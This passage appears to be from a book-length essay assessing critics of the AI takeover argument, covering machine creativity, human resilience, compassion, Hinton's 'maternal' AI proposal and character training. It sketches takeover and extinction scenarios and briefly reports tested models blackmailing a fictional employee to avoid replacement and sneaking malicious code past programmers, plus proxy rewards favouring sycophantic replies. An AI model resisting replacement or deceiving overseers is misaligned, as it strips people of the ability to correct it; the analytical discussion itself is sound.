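Safeguards improve only when somebody invents better ones, and some critics of the takeover argument are reassured by human inventiveness. They tend to treat two claims as one: that machines lack creativity and so could never outmanoeuvre people, and that people are resourceful enough to survive and contain a dangerous machine, however clever it is. Research on what AI can invent is relevant to the first claim, but the second depends more on how hard it would be for a machine to reach everyone and how soon anyone would notice the attempt.

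### What machines might lack

Alex Kantrowitz, a journalist who founded the newsletter and podcast Big Technology, told Big Think that "AI cannot really generalize beyond its training data" and that it won't be able to come up with new schools of thought. He granted that it "definitely looks at the world in fresh ways". The interview, which Freethink also published as *Technology expert tells us why the AI "doomer" narrative is all wrong*, dates from November 2024 at the latest, so he was talking about models that are now at least two years old.

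Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a fugue that nobody has written before. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not have thought under the old ones. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries that his axioms ruled out.

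Kantrowitz seems to concede combination with the phrase "fresh ways," but a new school of thought would need transformation. The remark about training data could also rule out exploration, depending on what "beyond" means. A new sonnet is beyond the training data in the sense that the data don't contain it, but they do contain thousands of other sonnets.

### Guessing at explanations

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, David Deutsch (2019), the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, gives a more exact account of what is missing. He follows Karl Popper in describing creativity as guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each step is for to copy it properly. Weighing up the guesses they already have won't help if the right one isn't among them.

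Deutsch thinks AI has improved by moving in the opposite direction. Since Alan Turing's first design for a chess program in 1948, programmers have made chess engines stronger by confining their search to the moves most likely to lead to checkmate. A person can decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the best one, or can invent a different game. A chess engine can do neither, and Deutsch says it is able to play chess because of this limitation.

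At a meeting on 24 September 2025, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a language model solving quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that a future GPT-8 would convince him that it was generally intelligent if it solved the problem and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. He considers choosing what to work on to be part of thinking.

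*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to language models, which it says have no curiosity and no problems they chose themselves. It also criticizes forecasts such as *AI 2027* using Popper's argument that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict tomorrow's discoveries would already have made them. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed story about what a future AI will invent. It doesn't rule out forecasts of how fast discoveries will come, since a publisher can expect thousands of new novels next year without being able to write one of them. The argument also counts against certainty that AI will never discover what it would need for a takeover.

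Deutsch's view is less comforting than it first looks, because he expects people to build a truly creative machine one day and doesn't think it would take orders. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he told Steven Pinker that creativity and obedience contradict each other. He imagined a machine built in 1900 to find better ways of generating electricity. If its makers had prevented it from thinking about uranium, which nobody then connected with power stations, it could never have invented nuclear power. He argued that the machine would also need values it could revise in order to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight. Pinker answered that a machine might need complete freedom to consider ideas but no freedom to choose its goals.

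Pinker seems to be right. Switching from steam to uranium changes the plan, but the goal is still electricity. Yet his answer does not rule out a machine that is endlessly inventive about means and never questions its goal, which is the kind Bostrom warns about.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AI can go beyond its training data in at least some sense. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which no one had been able to solve, so there was no answer to copy. A smaller result from 2025 makes it easier to see what kind of creativity such work involves.

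Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, to draw graphics and run AI models. The standard method for multiplying two-by-two grids takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A four-by-four grid is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 8 × 8 = 64. For grids of complex numbers, nobody improved on 49 with a method that also works on larger grids built from blocks. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found one that takes 48.

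AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. People had worked on the problem for 56 years without finding the 48-step method, so it was not in any model's training data. Kantrowitz's statement is false if it means that AI can't produce new knowledge.

This was exploratory creativity, though. People had decided what counts as a method for multiplying matrices, chosen the problem and supplied the test. Roitblat (2025) calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and argues that models succeed because people have already solved most of the problem, leaving only simple computations. He also thinks that available methods can't solve some problems, such as those that require a flash of insight. He is right about how much people contribute, but the remaining work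 is harder than he suggests, since mathematicians had the same well-structured problem for half a century and didn't find the answer.

The Navier–Stokes result is harder to classify, because mathematicians can take years to decide whether a proof settled a famous question with known methods or introduced an idea that changes how a whole field works. People chose that problem too, so the result meets only part of the test Deutsch accepted. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has pointed to the same gap. Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's next hurdle is to start asking questions, not to answer more complex ones.

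A system might be dangerous without that kind of creativity. Someone breaking into a computer network looks for weaknesses within rules that other people wrote, and finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. AlphaEvolve succeeded at mathematics in a similar setting. Winning over a government or running a factory in secret gives slower and less clear feedback, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that an AI could do those things.

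### Comparing people's ideas with a model's

Most creative work has no automatic test, so researchers compare people with AI in other ways. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. The best models scored higher than the average person, but the most creative people outscored every model. The test measures how widely someone's thoughts range, which helps with combining ideas, but it doesn't measure whether the ideas are any good.

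In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford ran a test closer to real work. They recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing, some to write research proposals and others to review proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. In the 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal, and reviewers judged the resulting papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, eliminating the model's lead. Forty-three projects is a small sample and newer models may do better, but the drop is a good reason not to take a high novelty rating at face value.

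The model in the 2024 experiment also repeated itself. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it produced on a topic, or 5 percent, were distinct. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a related effect in people who use AI. They asked 293 people to write very short stories, offered some of them ideas from GPT-4, and had 600 others rate the stories. The raters judged stories more creative when the writers had help from AI, especially when the writers were less creative. But the stories written with AI's help resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

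This sameness could help defenders, since a system that reuses the same few tricks is easier to anticipate. It could also hurt them, because if thousands of security staff ask similar models for advice, they may all overlook the same thing. None of these experiments tested defense, so both effects are guesses.

AlphaEvolve and these comparisons show that AI can combine ideas and explore within a set of rules, sometimes better than experts. Researchers still dispute whether it can transform the rules, partly because they have no agreed way to measure that.

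Kantrowitz's point about training data is more convincing as a claim about efficiency. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes what a leading company does to make its model handle a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare. Researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of data and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. A typical person has read and practised far less, yet can generalise to a much wider range of tasks. This matters because an attempt to seize power would involve many situations for which no practice data exist. But a company has to teach a model a skill only once for every later copy to have it.

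### If machines do become creative

Deutsch argues that human brains can think anything a machine can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, so a creative machine would not surpass people as far as people surpass insects. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other, and he regards all thinking as computation. He expects technology to even out the differences in speed and memory.

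Deutsch may be right about what people could understand in principle, but speed also matters in a contest with an AI. With enough pencils and paper, a person can carry out any calculation that a computer can. At one step per second, though, they would need almost 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps per second does in one second. People can use fast machines too, as Deutsch says, but they would have to be able to trust those machines.

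He is also confident because he thinks single-mindedness makes a thinker worse at dealing with surprises. His evidence is human prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, he argues, cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that hardly anybody invented anything. He therefore expects a creative mind forced into a single obsession to get stuck long before it turns the planet into paper clips.

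Part of his own account counts against this. He says the crude knowledge of those static cultures was still enough to make humans the top predators. If so, our ancestors came to dominate every other large animal just by knowing more than the animals did, even though they invented almost nothing in a typical lifetime.

### How would everyone die?

The claim about human resourcefulness doesn't require machines to be stupid. Its best-known defender is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. "Doomers", replied Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, keep "selling humanity short". (He and Kantrowitz also both ask who profits from the fear.)

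Marcus grants, for the sake of argument, that machines want to take over (which he doubts will happen any time soon), that they are superintelligent (which he presumes they will be eventually), and that nobody can unplug them. Somebody would still have to explain how all this leads to the death of every person, and Marcus says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction do it with "nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds its account of extinction weak. He also complains that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, agrees that most AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect it to begin.

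A year earlier, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus had written that he expected some people to survive because humans are genetically diverse, live all over the world and are remarkably resourceful. Genetic diversity makes it less likely that one disease would kill everyone, and geographic spread makes it harder to reach everyone.

This argument is strongest when the fates of different groups of people are independent. Suppose humanity consists of 1,000 isolated groups, and a catastrophe leaves each one only a 1 percent chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Their fates may be largely independent in a disaster that nobody directs, but not when an enemy hunts for survivors, because whatever lets it find one hidden group probably helps it find the next. If there is a 10 percent chance that the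 enemy can find and kill them all, the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent, however many groups there are.

At least one scenario does include such a search. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a passage from *AI 2027* in which biological weapons kill almost everyone and drones then hunt down the rest, including people in bunkers and on submarines. So there is an account of how everyone might die, but Marcus asked for more than a description. In the passage every step works, no one fights back or gets lucky, and there is no way of telling how likely that would be.

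Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with an amateur facing a chess engine doesn't fully answer Marcus. People are confident the engine would win because engines have beaten humans thousands of times under the same rules. No superhuman planner has ever tried to exterminate humanity, so there is no comparable record, and the details of how one might do it matter more.

### Losing control without dying out

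Even if Marcus is right about extinction, the takeover argument also covers permanent disempowerment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that "doom" is a catch-all term, which includes AI systems slipping beyond human control. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says AI safety advocates broadly agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether people would then die out. Wennerberg also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whose worries include people being enslaved or harmed as collateral damage.

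Billions of people could survive under an AI system that they could no longer correct. Their numbers and global spread protect them well against extinction but would help them less in resisting such a system. They would need to organise, and a system that controlled communications could make that difficult. Lawfare treats whether misaligned AI could overthrow humanity as an open question, and Marcus's point about war applies here too: people who predict defeat should be able to say something about how it would happen.

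Resourcefulness also takes time to work. Skeptic quotes an old warning from Yudkowsky that an AI "runs on a different timescale than you do", so people would lose before they had decided to act. That is more plausible for software than for anything that needs physical trials. People are also slow for reasons unrelated to how fast they think. Nobody in the Australian government, however ingenious, could have responded to the Medicare breach during the twelve weeks before OpenAI reported it.

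### Harm without originality

The Slammer worm of 2003 had no creativity, yet it spread too fast for anyone to stop it. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of four English sentences. It sent copies of itself to random internet addresses and infected any machine that had a certain flaw in its database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, David Moore and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000 of them. The flood of traffic disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

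Network operators contained the worm by blocking the kind of traffic it used, which worked because the worm had no other way to spread. The episode gives some support to Marcus's faith in people, but it doesn't support the idea that a machine has to be creative to get ahead of them. Creativity would have mattered after the block, when a more capable attacker would have looked for a way around it.

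Either claim can therefore be true without the other. Even if AI becomes as original as Einstein, people may still be too numerous and too scattered for it to wipe out. An AI that never has an original idea may still do great damage by repeating known methods very quickly on many machines. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do. She could be right, but such an AI could still take down a bank's systems.

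Marcus worries about this kind of danger himself. In July 2025 he raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI to about 3 percent. Two months earlier, he had considered extinction vanishingly unlikely. He changed his estimate after watching Elon Musk's company xAI struggle to control its Grok 4 chatbot, which was producing antisemitic abuse, not because the technology had impressed him more. He imagined what a reckless and very powerful person might do with an AI that had enormous reach but was "not necessarily very smart". He still expected people to survive. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he was warning that AI will lead to deaths and that letting companies regulate themselves is not enough.

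For a system like that, access matters more than originality. In the same interview, Kantrowitz said that nobody is giving AI the nuclear codes and that even the best human hackers can't get near weapons of mass destruction. This is a better reason for calm than his remark about training data, because limits on access stop dull systems and many clever ones. But those limits work only while people maintain them, and Marcus noted that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok within days of the chatbot's outbursts. The Slammer worm got in through a flaw for which Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but the owners of at least 75,000 machines had not installed it.

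## The argument from human compassion

Some critics of the takeover argument rely more on human compassion than on human creativity. They hold that people can care about one another and that machines can't. They variously conclude that people will always have work machines can't do, that "superhuman" is the wrong word for any machine, or that living people deserve the concern now going to hypothetical machines. The premise may well be true, but it is hardly reassuring by itself, because people who fear a takeover worry about a very capable machine that cares about nobody.

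### Work that needs a person

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China and now invests in AI companies, expects compassion to keep people in work. He made the case in his book *AI Superpowers* and in a TED talk of the same year, *How AI can save our humanity* (Lee, 2018). Lee places jobs on a chart with one axis for creativity and one for compassion:

| | Little compassion | Much compassion |
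|---|---|---|
| Little creativity | AI takes over the routine work | AI does the analysis and a person adds the warmth |
| Much creativity | Scientists and artists use AI as a tool | People do the work, with AI to help them |

In a hospital, for example, AI might diagnose a frightened patient while a nurse explains the diagnosis and stays with them. In his talk, Lee concedes that the chart isn't perfect, but he calls the result a blueprint for coexistence and wants societies to create many more jobs of compassion. He told IEEE Spectrum that half of all jobs were in danger.

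The chart works only if machines stay weak on both axes. Lee's later book, summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *AI 2041*, lists creativity, strategic thinking and analysis among the things AI cannot do, alongside work that needs a human touch. AlphaEvolve and the Navier–Stokes result have since weakened the claim about analysis, so Lee's case now depends more on compassion.

Lee also thinks a robot apocalypse is science fiction, and points out that nobody is close to building a machine with emotions. But a machine doesn't need emotions to resist people, as Omohundro's chess robot shows. Lee's chart is a forecast about jobs, based on the assumption that people will still decide who does which job.

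### What computers should not be asked to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cared more about what people should let machines do than about what machines can do. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements into questions. He was appalled when the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby seriously proposed giving such programs part of a therapist's work. In a passage quoted by the Danish computing museum Datamuseum.dk, Weizenbaum says he had assumed that a helper must "participate in the other's experience of those problems" to understand them.

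Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* turned this reaction into a general position. He distinguished deciding from choosing, as Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains. Deciding is calculation, which can eventually be programmed. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotions and other things outside mathematics. He thought people should never leave important decisions to computers, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

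Buchanan's (1976) *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes the book as an informal argument. Its premises are that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because no language captures all of human experience. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy.

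Buchanan, a computer scientist, found the opening premise harder to apply than it sounds. An election, for instance, deliberately treats voters as anonymous, and nobody is worse off. People who push the argument to its extreme end up preferring the worst human decision-maker to the best program. Buchanan instead asks that managers understand why a program reached its answer and stay able and willing to overrule it, and that programmers build systems that can show their reasoning. These requirements are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor now mean by control.

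Weizenbaum's views fit poorly with the case that fears of a takeover are overstated. He saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle reach, and insisted only that it would remain alien to some human concerns. He also warned that managers and physicians had stopped feeling responsible for decisions made by programs, often because the programs were too complex for anyone to follow. People can hand authority to machines in this way even if no machine seeks it. He wanted researchers to give up projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Buchanan objected that this would rule out almost any interesting research, including work on energy and transport. Buchanan was right about the rule in general, but it is hard to think of a project that fits the description better than building a superintelligence.

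### What the word "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she challenged Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people may lose control of "superhuman" AI. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) says she asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She writes that today's systems don't feel pain, joy, fear or love, and have no sense of their place in the world.

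She worries that calling a machine "superhuman" because it completes tasks faster reduces being human to completing tasks slowly. OpenAI's charter, an example of the thinking she opposes, defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition leaves out unpaid acts of care, such as sitting up all night with a bereaved friend.

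Vallor is right about the word "superhuman", and the takeover argument doesn't need it. A chess engine beats every living player without knowing what it is like to win. The risk of a takeover depends on whether AI systems will outperform people at planning, persuasion, programming and a few other things, and the argument loses nothing if that description replaces "superhuman". Vallor herself shares Bengio's concern about powerful, unpredictable AI in critical infrastructure and defence, and his sense that governing it is urgent, but she thinks he can make those arguments without calling the systems superhuman.

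One possible practical connection is that people who believe machines surpass them in every way that matters might hand over decisions more readily, as Weizenbaum saw managers doing. This is a plausible guess about psychology.

### The Church and living people

The Catholic Church has made the fullest statement that moral attention belongs to people. On 28 January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. It starts from the premise that intelligence is an essential part of how God created humans in the divine image. LaPresse (2025) quotes a passage on AI's inability "to replicate moral discernment" and to form authentic relationships. According to the Italian news agency 9colonne, the Church holds that AI should only complement human intelligence, and that nobody should treat it as a person, deify it or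 use it in place of human contact.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter to the whole Church, to AI. The letter is titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, and its subtitle is about safeguarding "the human person" in the time of AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its presentation on 25 May 2026, which the US Conference of Catholic Bishops covered in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Church leaders have been meeting Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade.

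None of this implies that a takeover is unlikely. *Antiqua et Nova* itself takes up the concern of some AI researchers that autonomous weapons could lead to an existential risk, and the Vatican's verdict there is that the danger deserves serious attention. A takeover would harm living people, after all. If it had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive, about 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives. The sum is only as good as the 1 percent, and someone can reasonably give more weight to a hungry child than to a number nobody knows how to check. But that is an objection to the estimate, and compassion doesn't supply a better one. (Whether worry about takeover really draws attention away from present harms is a separate, factual dispute.)

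Lee writes about what people will do for a living, Vallor about how they see themselves, and the Church about whom they have a duty to protect. A reader could agree with all three and still put the chance of a takeover at either 1 percent or 50 percent. Compassion bears directly on the takeover argument only if machines could acquire it, or something that serves the same function.

### How kind are the replies?

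Machines already do well at appearing compassionate. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts of an experience, five happy and five painful, and collected replies from people and from GPT-4. Participants read an account with one reply of each kind, rated how far each reply reflected the writer's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was (scored in reverse), and then picked the better reply.

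For the first two experiments, ten members of the public wrote replies, and a panel of graduate students and research assistants selected the five best writers. For the other two, the replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. The average compassion ratings, out of 5, were:

| Experiment | Human writers | Did readers know which reply was AI's? | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
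| 1 | Selected public | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | Selected public | Half of them | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Half of them | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

The labels reduced GPT-4's lead but didn't eliminate it. In the third experiment, it led by 0.83 points among readers who didn't know the source and by 0.38 among those who did. Its lead was larger for painful experiences than for happy ones.

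The comparison with "experts" reflects less badly on humans than it seems to. Crisis-line volunteers train to talk by telephone, where they can hear the caller's voice and ask follow-up questions, but in the study they had to write a single message to a stranger in a made-up situation. In a side comparison, readers rated the volunteers' replies about the same as those of the selected amateurs. The judges were also bystanders, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues stress, and nobody in the study received help while in distress.

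People seem to like AI's empathic replies partly because they follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) broke supportive messages down into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said or validating their feelings. They compared 3,265 replies from six AI models with 1,290 from people and found that people's replies varied more. A single template, a set sequence of tactics, fitted 83 to 90 percent of the AI replies and accounted for 81 to 92 percent of the text in those it fitted. The template still fitted 60 to 83 percent of a set of replies they had held back.

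Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, explains the formula's appeal as an effect of averaging. When hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guess an animal's weight, their errors cancel out and the average is more accurate than most individual guesses. A language model similarly combines millions of consoling messages, smoothing out the clumsiness of each. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy", Thornton says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

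### The same words from a person

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants in total, on whether it matters who people think is replying to them. In the basic version, each participant described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but half of the participants believed that another participant had written theirs, while the other half believed that an AI had.

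Participants found the replies more empathic when they believed a person had written them. In one of the studies the effect size was *d* = 0.34, or about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if belief made no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 people and found a somewhat larger effect, *d* = 0.47.

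The effect of the label also depended on the kind of empathy. According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, replies that showed understanding scored almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. Replies that claimed to share the person's feelings or care about their welfare scored higher when labeled as human. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately, and some waited just to have a person read what they had written, even though that person would not reply.

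In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a series of situations and each time chose to draw a reply from a deck accurately labeled "human" or one labeled "AI". In three studies, people chose the human deck 57, 58 and 62 percent of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher. When Wenger and colleagues replaced undergraduates' replies with carefully chosen human ones, many of them from the Toronto experiments, the AI's lead in the ratings shrank from more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale to about 0.2.

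### Why the ratings are not evidence of care

Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured how bystanders react to a text, while Rubin and colleagues measured how much a recipient's belief about the author adds to the text's effect on them. Neither group measured anything about the machine other than the wording it produced.

In the Rubin studies, the same kind of system wrote all the replies in response to the same kind of prompt, but participants' ratings still changed with the label. Their beliefs about a reply couldn't have affected what went on inside the model, so the difference in ratings tells us about the participants. In the Toronto experiments, GPT-4 wrote an empathetic reply because the researchers asked for one. A novelist could write one for a character they dislike. Wenger and colleagues even found that people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had,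 though a chatbot sacrifices nothing to write a paragraph.

The replies have value because they can make someone feel less alone at two in the morning. But for alignment, a reader's impression of compassion is a proxy, and training on a proxy has known problems. Suppose a company rewards a model for replies that users rate as caring. A user writes that they plan to stop taking their medication, and they give a warm message of support a 5 and a warm message that urges them to ring their doctor first a 4. Training will favour the first message, even though the second shows more care for the user. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, Thornton and the psychologist Desmond Ong, who reviewed this research, both raise a similar worry about chatbots that reinforce whatever a person already believes because agreement feels good.

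### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, accepts most of the takeover argument. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that smart AI systems will soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. He puts the chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans at 10 to 20 percent, according to *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025).

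Hinton doubts that people can keep control of AI much cleverer than they are, so he wants developers to make it care about people. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He adds that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This matches Bostrom's point that an agent usually has reason to keep the goals it has, which is usually a concern but would help people if the AI cared about them.

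The proposal has the right aim, because a system that cared about people would have a reason not to use its power against them, which ordinary safeguards can't provide. But Entrepreneur reports that Hinton told the conference he didn't know how to build one technically, only that researchers had to try. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* reports that he had held the view for just a few months and that he explained how an enormous amount of evolution had gone into the maternal instinct. Mothers can't bear the sound of their babies crying, and hormones reward them for nursing.

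Evolution's solution is a worrying model for an engineer because it relies on cues that usually go with a baby in need, and those cues can mislead. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's gape and calls trigger the same behaviour as a nest full of the warbler's own young. The error is much like that of the CoinRun agent, which ran to the right. A machine that found human distress intolerable could respond by helping the people in distress or by making sure it never heard from them.

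Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether there is any distinct maternal instinct to copy, and notes that Hinton himself mentioned the social pressure on mothers. If mothers care for their children partly because of pressure from neighbours, relatives and the law, an AI more powerful than all of them would escape that pressure. TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. This complaint doesn't affect the technical proposal, because a developer could drop the word "maternal" and keep the idea.

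A bigger difficulty is that the baby controls very little. It can get itself fed and picked up, but its mother rightly decides where it lives, what it may touch and when it goes to bed. Hinton has kept repeating the proposal, and TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother". Being unable to fire the machine is exactly what worries anyone who fears that people will permanently lose the power to correct their machines. Hinton's plan, if it worked, would prevent extinction but leave people disempowered, though well cared for. Human babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, and the metaphor has no obvious counterpart to that.

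One caring system is also not enough if there are many systems. Suppose 20 separately built systems are each powerful enough to do great harm, and each has a 98 percent chance of really caring about people. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 20 care is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so there is about a one in three chance that at least one doesn't. Hinton could reply that the caring systems would protect people from any that didn't care, and perhaps they would if they were stronger and noticed in time.

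### Training a character

AI companies have a less dramatic version of the same idea. In 2024, Anthropic announced that it had added "character training" to Claude 3, its chatbot at the time. Its researchers listed traits they wanted, such as curiosity, open-mindedness and a commitment to telling the truth. The model wrote messages from imaginary users that were relevant to a trait, then several answers to each message that fitted the trait. It ranked its answers by how well they fitted, and the researchers used the rankings to train it further. They checked by hand how each trait changed its behaviour. One trait was that the model should want a warm relationship with people while making it clear that it is an AI and can't form deep or lasting feelings for them.

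The model has already learned from human writing how kind, honest and cruel people behave, and the training makes some of those patterns more likely than others. Unlike Hinton's proposal, it does not try to reproduce hormones or an instinct. If Aaronson is right that intelligence and goals take some effort to separate, a model that has learned from so much human discussion of morality may be a good place to start.

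In late 2025, Sharan Maiya and co-authors published an open version of the method, *Open Character Training*. They trained three freely available models on eleven personas, including a humorous one and a deeply caring one. When users tried to talk the models out of character, the trained personas held up better than those set by written instructions alone, and the models lost little or none of their general ability. So character training does more than change a model's tone for a few sentences. But one of the personas was malevolent. The method strengthens whatever character the trainer chooses, so the outcome still depends on who the trainer is and which character they choose.

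### Kind words and costly choices

The main objection to this argument is that a model may express care for people without acting on it. A trainer sees what a model writes. A model that acts on concern for people and one that has merely learned what concerned people write can produce the same answers. If they do, they earn the same rewards, so the training does not favor one over the other.

A kind reply is weak evidence that a model cares about people, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a model that cares writes a kind reply 99 percent of the time and one that only imitates care does so 97 percent of the time. Each kind reply then multiplies the odds in favour of real care by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Someone who starts at 50 percent and reads ten such replies should move to about 55 percent, even if every reply counts as separate evidence. Now suppose the model must choose between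 helping a person and succeeding at its task, and it can't tell that anyone is watching. If the caring model helps 90 percent of the time and the imitating model 30 percent, a single helpful choice triples the odds and should move the same observer from 50 percent to 75. Tests of the second kind are the ones worth running, but they are hard to arrange because a capable model may suspect a test.

Defenders of character training have a fair answer to part of this. An agent's actions are also text, in the form of commands, emails and code, so the habits that shape its conversation may shape its conduct as well. "Care" in this sense doesn't require feeling. If a system reliably protects people even when it would be easier not to, whether it is dark inside, in Vallor's phrase, matters little for safety. A machine with rich emotions could also be dangerous, so the takeover question is separate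 here from the question of what makes people special.

Only experiments can settle how far the habits carry over, and the early signs are mixed. Anthropic had been training character into its models for more than a year when one of them, in a test, blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. The company doesn't rely on character alone. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgement, because the training might have failed and left the model with bad values that neither it nor anyone else has noticed.

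## What current systems show about unintended goals

Since 2025, researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about how AI models act when a task gives them an incentive to do harm. In tests, models have blackmailed fictional executives, broken into a real company's systems and tried to get malicious code past a real programmer. People who fear a takeover interpret this behaviour as an early sign of misaligned goals, while sceptics attribute it to mistakes, or to language models playing a part that other people describe in human terms.

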